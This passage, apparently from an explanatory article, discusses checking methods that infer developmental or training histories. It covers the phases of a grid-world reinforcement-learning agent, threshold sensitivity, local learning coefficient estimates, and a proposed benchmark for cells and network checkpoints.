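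This network can also test methods that track features, since each mode keeps the same input and output patterns throughout training. A method is wrong if it reports that one mode died and another replaced it. But these modes never split, merge or depend on one another, so the network can't be used to test whether a method handles those cases correctly.

### Training phases defined by known policies

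In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic network whose behaviour they could still describe completely. They trained an agent, a simulated mouse, to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40 percent of episodes and in a random square in the rest. The mouse and cheese have only 14,520 possible arrangements, so the team could calculate the agent's probability of making each move (its policy) in every arrangement.

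Most runs in this setting went through three phases. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was. It then headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on a shortest route there. Finally, it went directly to the cheese.

The team wrote down the policies that belong to each phase and measured the distance from the agent's policy to the nearest of them. They counted the agent as in a phase if this distance was less than 15 percent of the largest possible distance. The meaning of these phases does not depend on the training data, unlike that of the states in a hidden Markov model.

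Their lengths still depend on the threshold. For thresholds between 8 and 16 percent, the median number of checkpoints from the second phase to the third stayed within 25 percent of its original value. The number from the first phase to the second changed more, and was up to 43 percent higher at a threshold of 8.5 percent. Above 16 percent, the method detected the second phase too early, because the threshold was larger than the distance between the first two phases. Below 5 percent, it detected no phases.

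The checkpoints were also spaced logarithmically, which makes these changes larger in training steps. If each checkpoint came 10 percent later than the one before, for example, ten checkpoints would multiply the step number by 2.6, and 43 percent more checkpoints would multiply it by 3.9.

At some other settings, the team never detected the second phase and concluded that the agent had skipped it. But the team would also have missed the phase if the agent had passed through it briefly between two checkpoints. A list of known phases can also be incomplete. In a few runs, the agent went through an additional phase in which it behaved optimally only when on one side of the cheese.

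Researchers can check measurements of a network's internal state against known phases. Elliott and colleagues estimated the **local learning coefficient**, which measures a solution's complexity based on how small changes to the weights affect performance. Across 25 runs, it averaged about 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, rising quickly at the transitions. But it also fell gradually during the third phase, while the policy hardly changed. Identifying stages from this measurement alone might therefore add one that doesn't match any stage in the agent's behaviour.

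### A test for both fields

The test proposed below could work for both cells and training runs. It is not an established benchmark, but researchers already use several of its parts, such as removing time points from a dense series and simulating cells whose histories are known.

1. **Record a dense history.** For cells, simulate 1,000 cells in dyngen with at least one branch, and store each cell's state at 50 times. For networks, train ten small networks briefly, fork each into ten copies with different data orders, and save 50 checkpoints of every copy.
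2. **Hide the links.** Choose five times and use each cell or copy at only one of them, as sequencing does. Remove all identifying labels. Describe the networks by their answers to a fixed set of questions, because their weights could make relatives too easy to recognise.
3. **Run the method.** Hide the times from pseudotime methods, but give them to transport methods, which need them.
4. **Score the order, branches and coupling separately.** A single combined score would conceal which part of the inference failed.

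| Score | What to measure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Share of pairs from different times in the right order | 50 percent for random guessing |
| Branches | Share of pairs correctly placed on the same branch or on different ones | The result after shuffling the branch labels |
| Coupling | Distance between an individual's predicted later states and its recorded one | The result after linking individuals at random |

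Researchers can check the inferred coupling against the recorded history, even though the method is never given the same individual twice. Chance limits how accurate any prediction can be. To estimate that limit, researchers can restart the simulator or fork the checkpoint many times from the same state and measure how much the later states vary.

In the example with states A, B and M, a memoryless method would score perfectly on ordering the three days and on separating C from D on Wednesday. But its predictions of which of Monday's cells became C would be no better than chance.

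Researchers could then repeat the test with fewer time points, with a rare stage missing, and with some branches sampled more heavily than others. They should also include a process without branches to see how often the method infers a false one. For cells, a second simulator with different rules would help show whether a good score depends on assumptions the method shares with the first simulator. For networks, a second task and architecture would serve the same purpose. In both cases, developers need to fix the method's settings before they see the true histories.
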